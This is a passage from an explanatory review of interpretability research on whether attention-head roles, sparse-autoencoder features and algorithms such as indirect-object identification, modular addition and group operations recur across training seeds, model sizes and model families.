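$$S_h^{(m)} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\!\big(A_h^m(p),\,A_{h'}^n(p)\big),$$

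where $A_h^m(p)$ is the head's pattern on prompt $p$, written out as one long list, and $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$.

As a toy example of the score, suppose each model has one layer with two heads, and the only prompt has two tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so a head's pattern depends on how the second token divides its attention. If the second token attends only to the first, the pattern is (1, 0, 1, 0). If it attends only to itself, the pattern is (1, 0, 0, 1), and if it splits its attention evenly, the pattern is (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

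The anchor, model A, has a look-back head and a stay head. Model B has a stay head and an even head. Model C has the same heads as A in the opposite order.

| Head in model A | Best match in B | Best match in C | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back | 0.87 (the even head) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Stay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The different order of heads in model C doesn't lower the score, so the score is robust to relabelling. But the score for the look-back head is still 0.87 in model B, which has no such head. Taking the best match always selects some head, and cosine similarity can overstate how alike two heads are. Even the look-back and stay heads, which treat the second token in opposite ways, have a similarity of 0.50, because every head has to treat the first token the same way.

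This forced agreement matters less in longer prompts, which may partly explain the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues also found as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. They attribute the fall to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer text.

### The dip in the middle layers

Bali and colleagues found that in an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Other designs showed the same pattern, with stable heads near the input and output and less stable ones in between. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the model.

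A head might match poorly within its own layer because its counterpart is in a different layer of the second model. Bali and colleagues checked this by searching all of that model's layers. Scores rose only slightly, and most heads' best matches were still at the same depth. In the middle layers, more of the best matches came from neighbouring layers, but the dip in scores remained. So, contrary to the weak reading, most of these low scores don't come from roles that moved intact to other layers.

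They also don't show that the second model lacks the function, because the score covers only the attention pattern and not what a head copies. Two heads can share a pattern but copy different things. They can also make similar contributions with different patterns if the tokens they attend to carry the same information by that point in the network.

High scores can also be misleading, because heads are often inactive. Gurnee and colleagues describe how heads often put nearly all their attention on the marker at the start of the text. The marker contributes very little to their output, so this in effect switches them off. Two heads that are inactive on most prompts will have almost identical attention patterns, even if they have different functions on the few prompts that activate them. For example, a name mover and another specialised head could look alike in text without names.

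The difference between layers may also partly reflect how much heads vary within a single model. Bali and colleagues found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while those in the middle are more distinct. Where all heads are alike, almost any head in the second model will be a good match. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline for such matches, but the head score has no such correction. It also lets two heads in the anchor match the same head in the second model, so a layer can score well even if some heads in the second model have no counterpart.

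### Weight decay and the residual stream

Heads matched better across seeds when models were trained with AdamW instead of Adam. AdamW works like Adam but also shrinks the weights slightly at each step (weight decay). The improvement was clear in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLP blocks and in all models without them, but small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. Prediction quality was nearly the same with both optimisers.

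Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with large query weights, which help to determine the attention pattern, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was −0.84 in the 8-layer, 8-head model with Adam but ranged from −0.03 to −0.77 in the other 8-layer models. (In the 2-layer models it is always 1 or −1 because there are only two points.) Limiting the growth of weights is therefore a reasonable but unproven explanation for the improvement.

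The 12-layer AdamW runs used twice the learning rate of the Adam runs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay. The 8-layer models provide better evidence because the learning rate was the same in all runs of the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models. Developers usually train language models with some form of weight decay, so the Adam models' scores probably understate how well heads would match in typical models.

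The residual stream appeared to vary less between seeds than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the streams of pairs of models. CKA involves making a table for each model of how similar its activations are for each pair of prompts, then measuring how similar the two tables are. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change its table, so CKA isn't affected by the stream's arbitrary coordinate system.

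This result fits the idea that different heads can add up to much the same running total. But CKA and the head score are different measures, so a higher number on one than on the other doesn't by itself show greater stability. A direct comparison of the heads and the stream would need the same measure for both, such as CKA computed on the heads' outputs.

Bali and colleagues also tested whether the unstable heads matter to the model. They switched off each head in the anchor, measured how much worse the model predicted 100 prompts, and correlated this damage with the head's stability within each layer. They report that in deeper layers, unstable heads become more important than their peers. If so, the heads most worth explaining would be the hardest to find again in another model. This is only a hypothesis at present, because each correlation rests on the 8, 12 or 16 heads of one layer in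 one model, and they themselves describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy.

### Regular in time, less so in place

Previous-token heads are a good test of whether a simple role recurs, because almost any language model could use one. Trott looked for them in PolyPythias, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained these models, had found that training went very similarly across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. But they had mainly compared test performance and the linguistic information that simple classifiers could extract from the activations, not individual heads.

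Trott ran ten English stories through each model at 16 points in training. For each head, he computed the average share of attention that a token pays to the token just before it:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,\,i-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence. A perfect previous-token head would score 1. He then took the highest-scoring head at each point in training and followed that maximum over time.

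The maximum started to rise sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in every size of model. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier and was steeper, and the final maximum was higher. Data order also differs between these seeds, so a particular document at a particular moment can't be the trigger.

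Any two curves that start low, rise once at around the same time and then level off will correlate strongly, so these correlations are less informative than the common onset.

Position varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The position results are also less secure, because they changed when Trott replaced his measure with the ratio of previous-token attention to a token's attention to itself. The timing results stayed the same.

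Trott selected heads only by their attention patterns and, as he points out, didn't test what they contribute to predictions. His results therefore show that a head with the right attention pattern appears reliably in each run, which is necessary but not sufficient for the role to recur.

### How many heads carry the answer

Attention patterns can't show whether a head matters to a particular task. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by transplanting activity from one input to another. They looked for the smallest set of components whose transplanted activity is enough to change the network's answer.

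He and colleagues began with 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units. The networks read six binary digits one at a time and had to report after each digit whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 learned to do this without errors. To find the units that carry the running answer, the researchers let a network read three digits, replaced the activity of some units with the values that three other digits would have produced, and let it read the remaining digits. The replacement succeeded if the final output was correct for a sequence that began with the other three digits.

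They did this for every possible set of units and every combination of digits. They counted a set as sufficient if its transplant succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. By this standard, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. The same perfect behaviour can therefore depend on different numbers of units, a difference that reordering the units can't explain.

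He and colleagues then applied the method to indirect object identification in the same five GPT-2 small seeds that Gurnee and colleagues studied, and in OpenAI's original GPT-2 small. They paired sentences that differed only in which name was repeated, so that "Mary" was right for one and "John" for the other. At the last token, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with the same heads' outputs from the paired sentence. They counted the replacement as successful if the model then preferred the paired sentence's answer.

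For each model, they picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 sentence pairs. They also tested every single head and every pair among all 144 heads. In each of the five retrained models, exactly one pair of heads passed the 90 per cent threshold:

| Seed | Sufficient pair | Success with best single head | Success with the pair | Heads needed at a 95% threshold |
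|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 8.4 and 10.10 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 2 |
| 49 | 8.0 and 10.7 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 3 |
| 81 | 8.7 and 10.5 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 2 |
| 343 | 8.6 and 10.0 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 3 |
| 777 | 8.7 and 9.0 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 2 |

The table clearly supports the weak reading of "components differ". Every pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, but the head numbers vary. Head 8.7 appears twice, but with 12 heads in a layer, at least two of five models would share a number by chance about 62 per cent of the time, so the repeat isn't evidence of a fixed position.

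Support for the strong reading depends on the threshold. At 90 per cent, all five models need two heads, but at 95 per cent, two of them need three. The pairs in seeds 49 and 343 passed the 90 per cent threshold by less than one percentage point, so a threshold of 91 per cent would separate them from the others. He and colleagues also followed one of these models over the second half of its training. At the 95 per cent threshold, the number of heads it needed went from two to three and back to two, while its accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3 and 99.2 per cent. The number of heads needed can therefore vary as much within a single run as between seeds.

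OpenAI's model needs three heads (7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) at the 90 per cent threshold. All three are among the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues found by a different method, which is good evidence that the transplant identifies components with a real role in the task. But OpenAI trained that model on different data and with a different recipe, so we can't attribute its extra head to the seed. The transplant also doesn't show what the heads in the other five models do. They carry enough information to change the answer, but they may not be S-inhibition heads.

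Comparisons of this kind need many sentences, because sampling error alone could easily make two seeds appear to have circuits of different sizes. He and colleagues examined how often a researcher who estimates success rates from a sample would misjudge whether a set of a given size is enough. When the best set actually fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, the researcher would wrongly call it sufficient 38 per cent of the time with 100 sentence pairs and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

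### Features and the seed of the dictionary

If neurons mix several concepts, the features of a sparse autoencoder might be a better unit to compare across runs. But a sparse autoencoder is itself a trained network with its own random seed, and training it twice on the same model can give different features. A difference between the features found in two models can therefore come from the models or from the autoencoders.

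In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model and data fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random seed. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one MLP block of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, only about 30 per cent of the features were shared between seeds. Because the language model was identical each time, this difference came from the autoencoder's seed, and any comparison of features between two models has to take it into account.

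Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give a more hopeful account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed, very large set of basic features, with only a few active for any one text. They prove that under certain conditions, including the right number of active features per text, a dictionary too small to hold all the features will recover the most common ones. A larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones.

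They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. The overlap for principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions in data, was mostly zero and never more than 15 per cent.

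Previous studies found that a broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues found cases in which the broad feature disappeared at intermediate sizes and came back in the largest dictionaries. This suggests that some of the instability comes from dictionaries that are too small. But they varied the dictionary's size and training data, not the model's seed, so their results don't show that two separately trained models contain the same features.

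In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, trained a dictionary on one Pythia-70M model and applied it to copies trained from different random seeds, using nine seeds in all. He scored how well the dictionary reconstructed their activations, with 1 being perfect and 0 no better than always guessing the average. The scores were negative from the second block on, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.99 after he fitted a single rotation from one model's residual stream to the other's.

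The failure without a rotation is expected if the residual stream's coordinate system is arbitrary. The recovery with a rotation is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks, because random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98 in a control. A high score therefore requires only that the rotation line up the overall shape of the two sets of activations, even if the models don't share particular features.

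Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with his explanation. He reports that the rotations between models look completely random, but also that the dictionaries' feature directions match at a cosine of more than 0.9 before any rotation. In this model's 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of around 0.04, and even the best match among thousands would be far below 0.9. Such a match might arise if all the dictionaries started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, but then it would not be evidence about the models.

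### How small the retrained models are

The language models that these studies retrained from several seeds are all small. The largest that Bali and colleagues used has 124 million parameters, GPT-2 medium has about 355 million, and the largest PolyPythias model has 410 million. Llama 3, which Paulo and Belrose trained their dictionaries on, is about 20 times as large as that PolyPythias model but is still small by current standards.

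The trends within this range give conflicting evidence about larger models. In Bali and colleagues' experiments, deeper models had less stable middle layers, which suggests that heads would become harder to match. GPT-2 medium also had a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small. But Pythia-160M, which is much closer in size to GPT-2 small, had about the same share as GPT-2 medium, so size can't be the only cause. In contrast, Trott found that larger models developed previous-token heads on more similar schedules than smaller models did.

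He and colleagues applied their transplant method to models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, but these models differ in size and training as well as seed. In the Qwen2.5 family, naming a country's capital depends on two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. All three models answer almost perfectly, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference in the number of heads, and in this family the number doesn't rise steadily with size either. Someone would have to retrain at least one of these models from scratch with a different seed to find out how much of such a difference is due to the seed.

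## Whether the algorithm recurs when the components change

Two networks can go through the same steps even if different heads carry them out. Premise 1 of the argument relies on this, and its main source is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, by Curt Tigges and colleagues. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved 154 snapshots of each model during training on 300 billion tokens. They used the snapshots to look for circuits throughout training, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

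They used four simple tasks:

- Indirect object identification (IOI), the task with John and Mary.
- Greater-than: after "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should choose a number above 32.
- Gendered pronouns: after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", it should prefer "he" to "she".
- Subject-verb agreement: after "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

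Each sentence has a corrupted partner that calls for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". Tigges and colleagues scored each connection in the model by estimating how much the result would change if that connection took its value from the corrupted sentence. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when all other connections took corrupted values.

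### When the roles appear

Tigges and colleagues tested the heads in these circuits for four roles. Two, name movers and induction heads, are familiar from GPT-2 small. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" or "12" after "11", and help with the greater-than task. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that has already appeared in the text when the model is about to predict it again.

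Each role has its own test. For successor heads, the researchers computed from the weights which words a head would promote if it attended to a given number, day or month. The head's score is the share of cases in which the true successor outranked every other item on the list. For induction heads, they fed the model a repeated sequence and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

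In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens and successor heads at around the same time. The ability to do the greater-than task followed immediately. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads appeared in the same period, but developed at different speeds and to different strengths.

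Larger models didn't always learn sooner. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the learning curves of the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models looked more like the 160-million-parameter model's.

All Pythia models trained on the same data, which could explain why the timing agrees. However, Trott's previous-token heads developed on a common schedule even when the data order differed.

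### Roles that move during training

The heads that play these roles change within a single training run. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. This model has 12 layers, so the successor role moved from the middle of the network to the last layer. Performance on the tasks stayed steady as the heads changed.

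Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which other components make up for one that fails, may contribute to this steadiness, but they didn't test it. They also measured how much the circuit at each snapshot overlapped with earlier ones. The larger models generally kept more of the same components and had fewer abrupt changes, but the circuit for gendered pronouns could still change considerably late in training.

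### Three measures of the IOI algorithm

To find out whether the algorithm changes along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the 160-million-parameter model solves IOI at the end of training. The steps largely match those in GPT-2 small.

The copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help, because they mostly suppress the name that occurs twice.

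The researchers then used path patching to measure how much of each step depends on heads of the expected kind:

| Step | Effect measured | Compared with | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads on the answer | All heads' direct effects on the answer | Above 70% |
| Steering | S-inhibition heads on the name movers | All earlier heads' effects on the name movers | Generally above 50% |
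| Detection | Induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads | All earlier heads' effects on the S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |

Suppose that disrupting every earlier head's influence on the name movers cuts the lead of "Mary" over "John" by 2 points, and that disrupting only the S-inhibition heads' influence cuts it by 1.5. The second measure is then 75 per cent. If the model switched to a different method, unclassified heads would account for more of the reduction and the percentage would fall.

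No such fall occurred. Once the circuit had formed, all three measures stayed fairly level for the rest of training, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The 70-million model never learned the task.)

These percentages depend on how strictly heads are classified, and Tigges and colleagues were lenient. They counted a head as a name mover if its copying score was at least 10 per cent, whereas Wang and colleagues' name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95 per cent. For the detection step, a head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average and its attention patterns looked right on inspection. The results are therefore good evidence that heads of roughly these kinds continue to perform most of the computation, but weaker evidence that the details stay the same.

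Some details did differ between model sizes. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, while the larger models do. Larger models also used more components. The correlation between model size and average circuit size ranged from 0.6 for the gendered-pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task. Tigges and colleagues attribute this to more heads taking on the same role, so one head in a small model may correspond to a group of heads in a large one.

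The study varied training time and model size but never trained the same model from two seeds. Each size starts from its own random weights, so agreement between sizes is indirect evidence that the algorithm doesn't depend on one particular set of starting weights. But it can't show how often a new seed at a fixed size would lead to a different algorithm. Researchers have examined that more directly in networks small enough to describe almost completely.

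### Group operations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations that one can carry out in succession and undo, such as the turns of a dial or the ways to reorder five cards. Given two elements $a$ and $b$, the network has to output their combination $ab$. For the reorderings of five cards, it has to choose among 120 answers.

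Chughtai and colleagues proposed a method that works for every finite group. It uses what mathematicians call a representation, a rule $\rho$ that assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

1. Turn $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score each candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})$.

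The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which results when $c = ab$. So the right answer gets the highest score, though other elements tie with it if the representation assigns them the same matrix.

On a 12-hour dial, for example, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Let $\rho$ map each hour $h$ to a rotation by $30h$ degrees, so that 7 and 8 become rotations by 210 and 240 degrees. Their product is a rotation by 450 degrees, which is the same as 90. A candidate whose rotation differs from this by an angle $\theta$ scores $2\cos\theta$, the trace of a rotation by $\theta$. The candidate 3 therefore scores 2, the candidate 4 scores 1.73, and the candidate 9, opposite 3 on the dial, scores −2.

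The dial has other representations. One turns each hour into a rotation by 60 degrees, and another by 150 degrees. Every finite group has a limited number of basic representations, and each gives a separate circuit. A network can use any selection of these circuits and add up their scores, because the scores from each circuit peak at the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues looked most closely at a network trained on reorderings of five objects. It used two of the six non-trivial basic representations. One of them, the "sign" representation, records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The two representations together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When the researchers kept only this part of the scores, the loss on test examples fell by 70 per cent, so most of what they removed was noise.

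Networks trained from different random seeds differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore see their results as evidence for weak universality, in which similarly trained models follow the same principles but build different circuits from them, and against strong universality, in which all such models contain the same features and circuits.

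Someone studying the anatomy of such networks could list every possible component but couldn't predict which ones the next network will contain. The list would resemble the periodic table of features that Olah and colleagues imagined, except that each network contains only some of the elements.

Later work disputed even the shared principle. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead of matrix multiplication, as McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) recount in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. A coset is a class of elements that are alike in some respect. If we sort the numbers 0 to 5 by their remainder after division by 3, we get the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A network can combine facts about which cosets the answer belongs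 to until only one candidate remains.

In simple cases the two descriptions overlap. The sign representation assigns 1 to every even reordering and −1 to every odd one, and these two sets of reorderings are also cosets. For larger matrices, the descriptions imply different intermediate steps. Chughtai and colleagues supported their description with output scores, weights, activations and ablations, so even a well-tested account of a small network can be open to revision.

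### The clock and the pizza

The simplest case of a group operation is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some $n$. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is modular addition with $n = 12$. Even for this task, researchers have reached different conclusions about whether networks use the same algorithm.

As McCracken and colleagues relate, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed small transformers trained on modular addition and found that they place each number on a circle and add the angles. This method later became known as the clock. Each network used several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, or frequencies. With $w = 2\pi k/n$ for frequency $k$, the clock computes the cosine and sine of $w(a+b)$, which requires multiplying the inputs, since

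$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a second method. The network again places the two numbers on a circle, but then averages their positions, which gives a point inside the circle. The angle of this point is halfway between the angles of the two numbers, so doubling it gives the angle of their sum. The doubling requires only absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

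The dial shows how the two methods differ in practice. For 7 and 8, the average points in the direction of 225 degrees, and doubling this gives 450, or 3 o'clock. The average lies close to the rim, at 0.97 of the radius, so the signal is strong. For 1 and 6, it lies at only 0.26 of the radius, and for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, it falls on the centre and gives no direction at all. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the pizza's score for a candidate $c$ as

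$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The clock's score lacks the first factor, so a researcher can tell the methods apart by checking whether the network's scores depend on how far apart the inputs are. Because a pizza network's scores do depend on this distance, it needs several frequencies. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

The choice between the clock and pizza algorithms depended on the network's design and training settings. Transformers that attended equally to both numbers used the pizza, while those that could learn where to attend tended to use the clock. Zhong and colleagues also found both algorithms in the same network. This is therefore better evidence that algorithms differ between designs than between seeds.

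### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that both methods are versions of one more abstract method. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

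A neuron can hold such a list if its activity follows a wave. For $n = 6$ and frequency 2, the wave $\cos(2\pi \cdot 2a/6)$ equals 1 at $a = 0$ and $a = 3$ and −0.5 at the other numbers. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the neuron responds only to the coset {0, 3}.

The theorem applies only when $n$ can be split into factors, but networks also learn addition for prime $n$. For $n = 7$, the same wave is 1 at 0, 0.62 at 3 and 4, and negative elsewhere, so the neuron responds to {3, 0, 4}, most strongly to 0. These numbers are neighbours when counting round the circle in steps of 4, and McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons of other frequencies respond to other sets, and the waves reinforce each other most at the right answer.

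They also prove that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up $m$ waves with randomly chosen frequencies, which all peak at the right answer. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats every other candidate by more than a fraction $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $n = 113$, a probability of 90 per cent and a margin of one tenth, this requires six frequencies. For an $n$ ten times as large, it requires eight. McCracken and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth when they trained clock, pizza and MLP networks on many values of $n$.

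McCracken and colleagues tested MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In many of these networks, they could replace the neurons' activity with fitted waves without losing accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers required a second type of wave. MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable input embedding were an exception in that they learned all $n/2$ frequencies, and the researchers say they don't know why.

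The abstract algorithm is broad enough that many different mechanisms count as examples of it. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that any wave-shaped neuron responds to an approximate coset, so once we know that the neurons are wave-shaped, much of the claimed unity follows from the definition. The experiments are still informative, because networks could have solved the task without waves, but multiplying and averaging remain different operations. McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at Marr's computational level, not his algorithmic level.

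So whether two of these networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes:

| Level of description | A clock and a pizza network | Two clock networks from different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the numbers correctly | Same | Same |
| Combines approximate cosets | Same | Same |
| Multiplies or averages the inputs | Different | Same |
| Which frequencies it uses | Can differ | Can differ |
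| Which neurons carry each frequency | Not comparable by position | Not comparable by position |

Whether the IOI algorithm recurs also depends on how it is described. All the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues analysed share it if it is "detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other", but the 160-million-parameter model has a different one if the description includes the use of duplicate-token heads. For finding corresponding parts, the most useful description is one that researchers can test on a new network. For example, they can sort its neurons by frequency even if it has learned different frequencies.

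### Comparing numbers in three model families

Larger language models differ in data, design and training recipe all at once. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six of them on yes-or-no questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" Four were Alibaba's Qwen models, one was from Meta's Llama 3 family and one was from Google's Gemma 2 family. All six scored at least 98 per cent.

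To find the responsible heads, the researchers swapped the two numbers in a question so that the right answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They then ran the model on the swapped question, but replaced one head's output with its output on the original question. An effect of 0 means the preference between "Yes" and "No" didn't change, and 1 means it fully returned to its value on the original question.

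| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Effect | Next strongest head | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 28 | 17.1 | 0.32 | 17.11 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 36 | 24.5 | 0.37 | 24.7 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 36 | 22.5 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28 | 18.15 | 0.22 | 20.1 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 32 | 15.4 | 0.23 | 13.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 42 | 25.8 | 0.08 | 38.14 | 0.07 |

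In the Qwen models, the leading heads appeared to create the signal. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. "Yes" and "No" questions were mixed before the layer with the leading heads and formed separate groups after it. Adding the same signal to a head's output shifted the model's answer and often reversed it. The two heads in the 3-billion-parameter model both received input from head 20.12. One fed a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other fed a neuron that promotes "No".

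The head numbers differ between the four Qwen models, and the 4-billion-parameter model has one leading head in that layer instead of two. But the strongest head is always between 61 and 67 per cent of the way up the network. In Trott's terms, the four models correspond in both function and relative position.

In Llama and Gemma, the two kinds of question begin to separate several layers before the strongest head, so that head seems to pass on or amplify a signal that arises elsewhere. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the computation over many components, and that similar performance doesn't imply a similar mechanism.

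The evidence for this conclusion is better for Gemma than for Llama. Gemma's strongest head has barely more effect than its second strongest. Llama's strongest head has more than twice the effect of its second strongest, a clearer lead than in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The early separation suggests that Llama's signal starts before this head, but the signal could still be localised in an earlier group of components. The plots could also miss an earlier signal in the Qwen models if it accounts for little of the overall variation.

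The Llama and Gemma models differ from the others in more than family. They are the two largest in the set and the only ones listed as instruction-tuned. Bhardia and colleagues also traced connections between heads only in the Qwen models, because they had no clear candidates in the others. They acknowledge that Llama and Gemma may have a circuit for the task that their methods couldn't isolate. The study is good evidence against assuming that a circuit found in one family exists in another, but it doesn't establish what the other families do instead.

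### A definition of equivalence

All these comparisons require someone to describe at least one model's algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to compare two models without such a description. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if everything that implements one also implements the other. They make this precise in several steps:

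1. A circuit is a set of variables, such as the activations of heads, together with the functions that connect them.
2. An interpretation is a simpler set of variables and connections, for example "repeated name" and "remaining name". It fits the circuit if one can map groups of components to these variables in a way that preserves cause and effect and gives nearly the same output.
3. The implementations of an interpretation are all the circuits on a given architecture that it fits in this sense. Different weights can give different implementations of the same interpretation.
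4. The distance between two interpretations is the distance between their sets of implementations. For each implementation in one set, find the closest one in the other set, and take the largest of these gaps in either direction.
5. Two interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen limit.

As a toy example of step 4, suppose the implementations lie on a line, with one set at 0, 1 and 2 and the other at 1, 2 and 5. Every member of the first set is within 1 of a member of the second. But the member at 5 is 3 away from the closest member of the first set, so the distance between the sets is 3. A single implementation that fits only one of the interpretations is enough to make the distance between them greater than zero.

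Sun and Toneva use whole sets because one circuit can fit several interpretations and one interpretation can fit several circuits. The comparison still depends on the chosen level of detail. At the most detailed level, the interpretation is the circuit itself, so only an identical circuit counts as equivalent. At the least detailed level, it specifies only the output, so every circuit with that output counts. Whether the clock and the pizza count as the same algorithm also depends on the level of description.

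No one can list all implementations, so Sun and Toneva prove limits on the distance $d_{interp}$ from something measurable, the error $d_{repr}$ that remains after translating one model's activations linearly into the other's:

$$\frac{d_{repr} - s}{L+1} \;\le\; d_{interp} \;\le\; d_{repr} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + s + 2\omega.$$

Here $s$ collects the differences between the models' outputs and the errors in linking each model's activations to its output. $L$ measures how sharply activations can change when the circuit changes slightly, and $\omega$ measures how much of the relevant circuit activity is missing from the activations. The terms $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation vary.

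The left side guarantees that the interpretations can't be close if the activations are very different and $s$ and $L$ are small. The right side guarantees that similar activations imply close interpretations, but only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are also small. If an interpretation is vague enough to fit many different circuits, this guarantee is weak even when two models have similar activations. Both sides also rest on assumptions that are hard to check in a large model, such as a bound on $L$.

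### Testing the definition on IOI

Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence between two models with a score they call congruity. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. Then they check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If its own variant is closer only about half the time, the two models are indistinguishable and the score is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, the score is 0. The method requires knowing which components belong to the circuit, but not a description of the algorithm.

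Sun and Toneva tested the score on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and they generated 100 different networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related two algorithms were.

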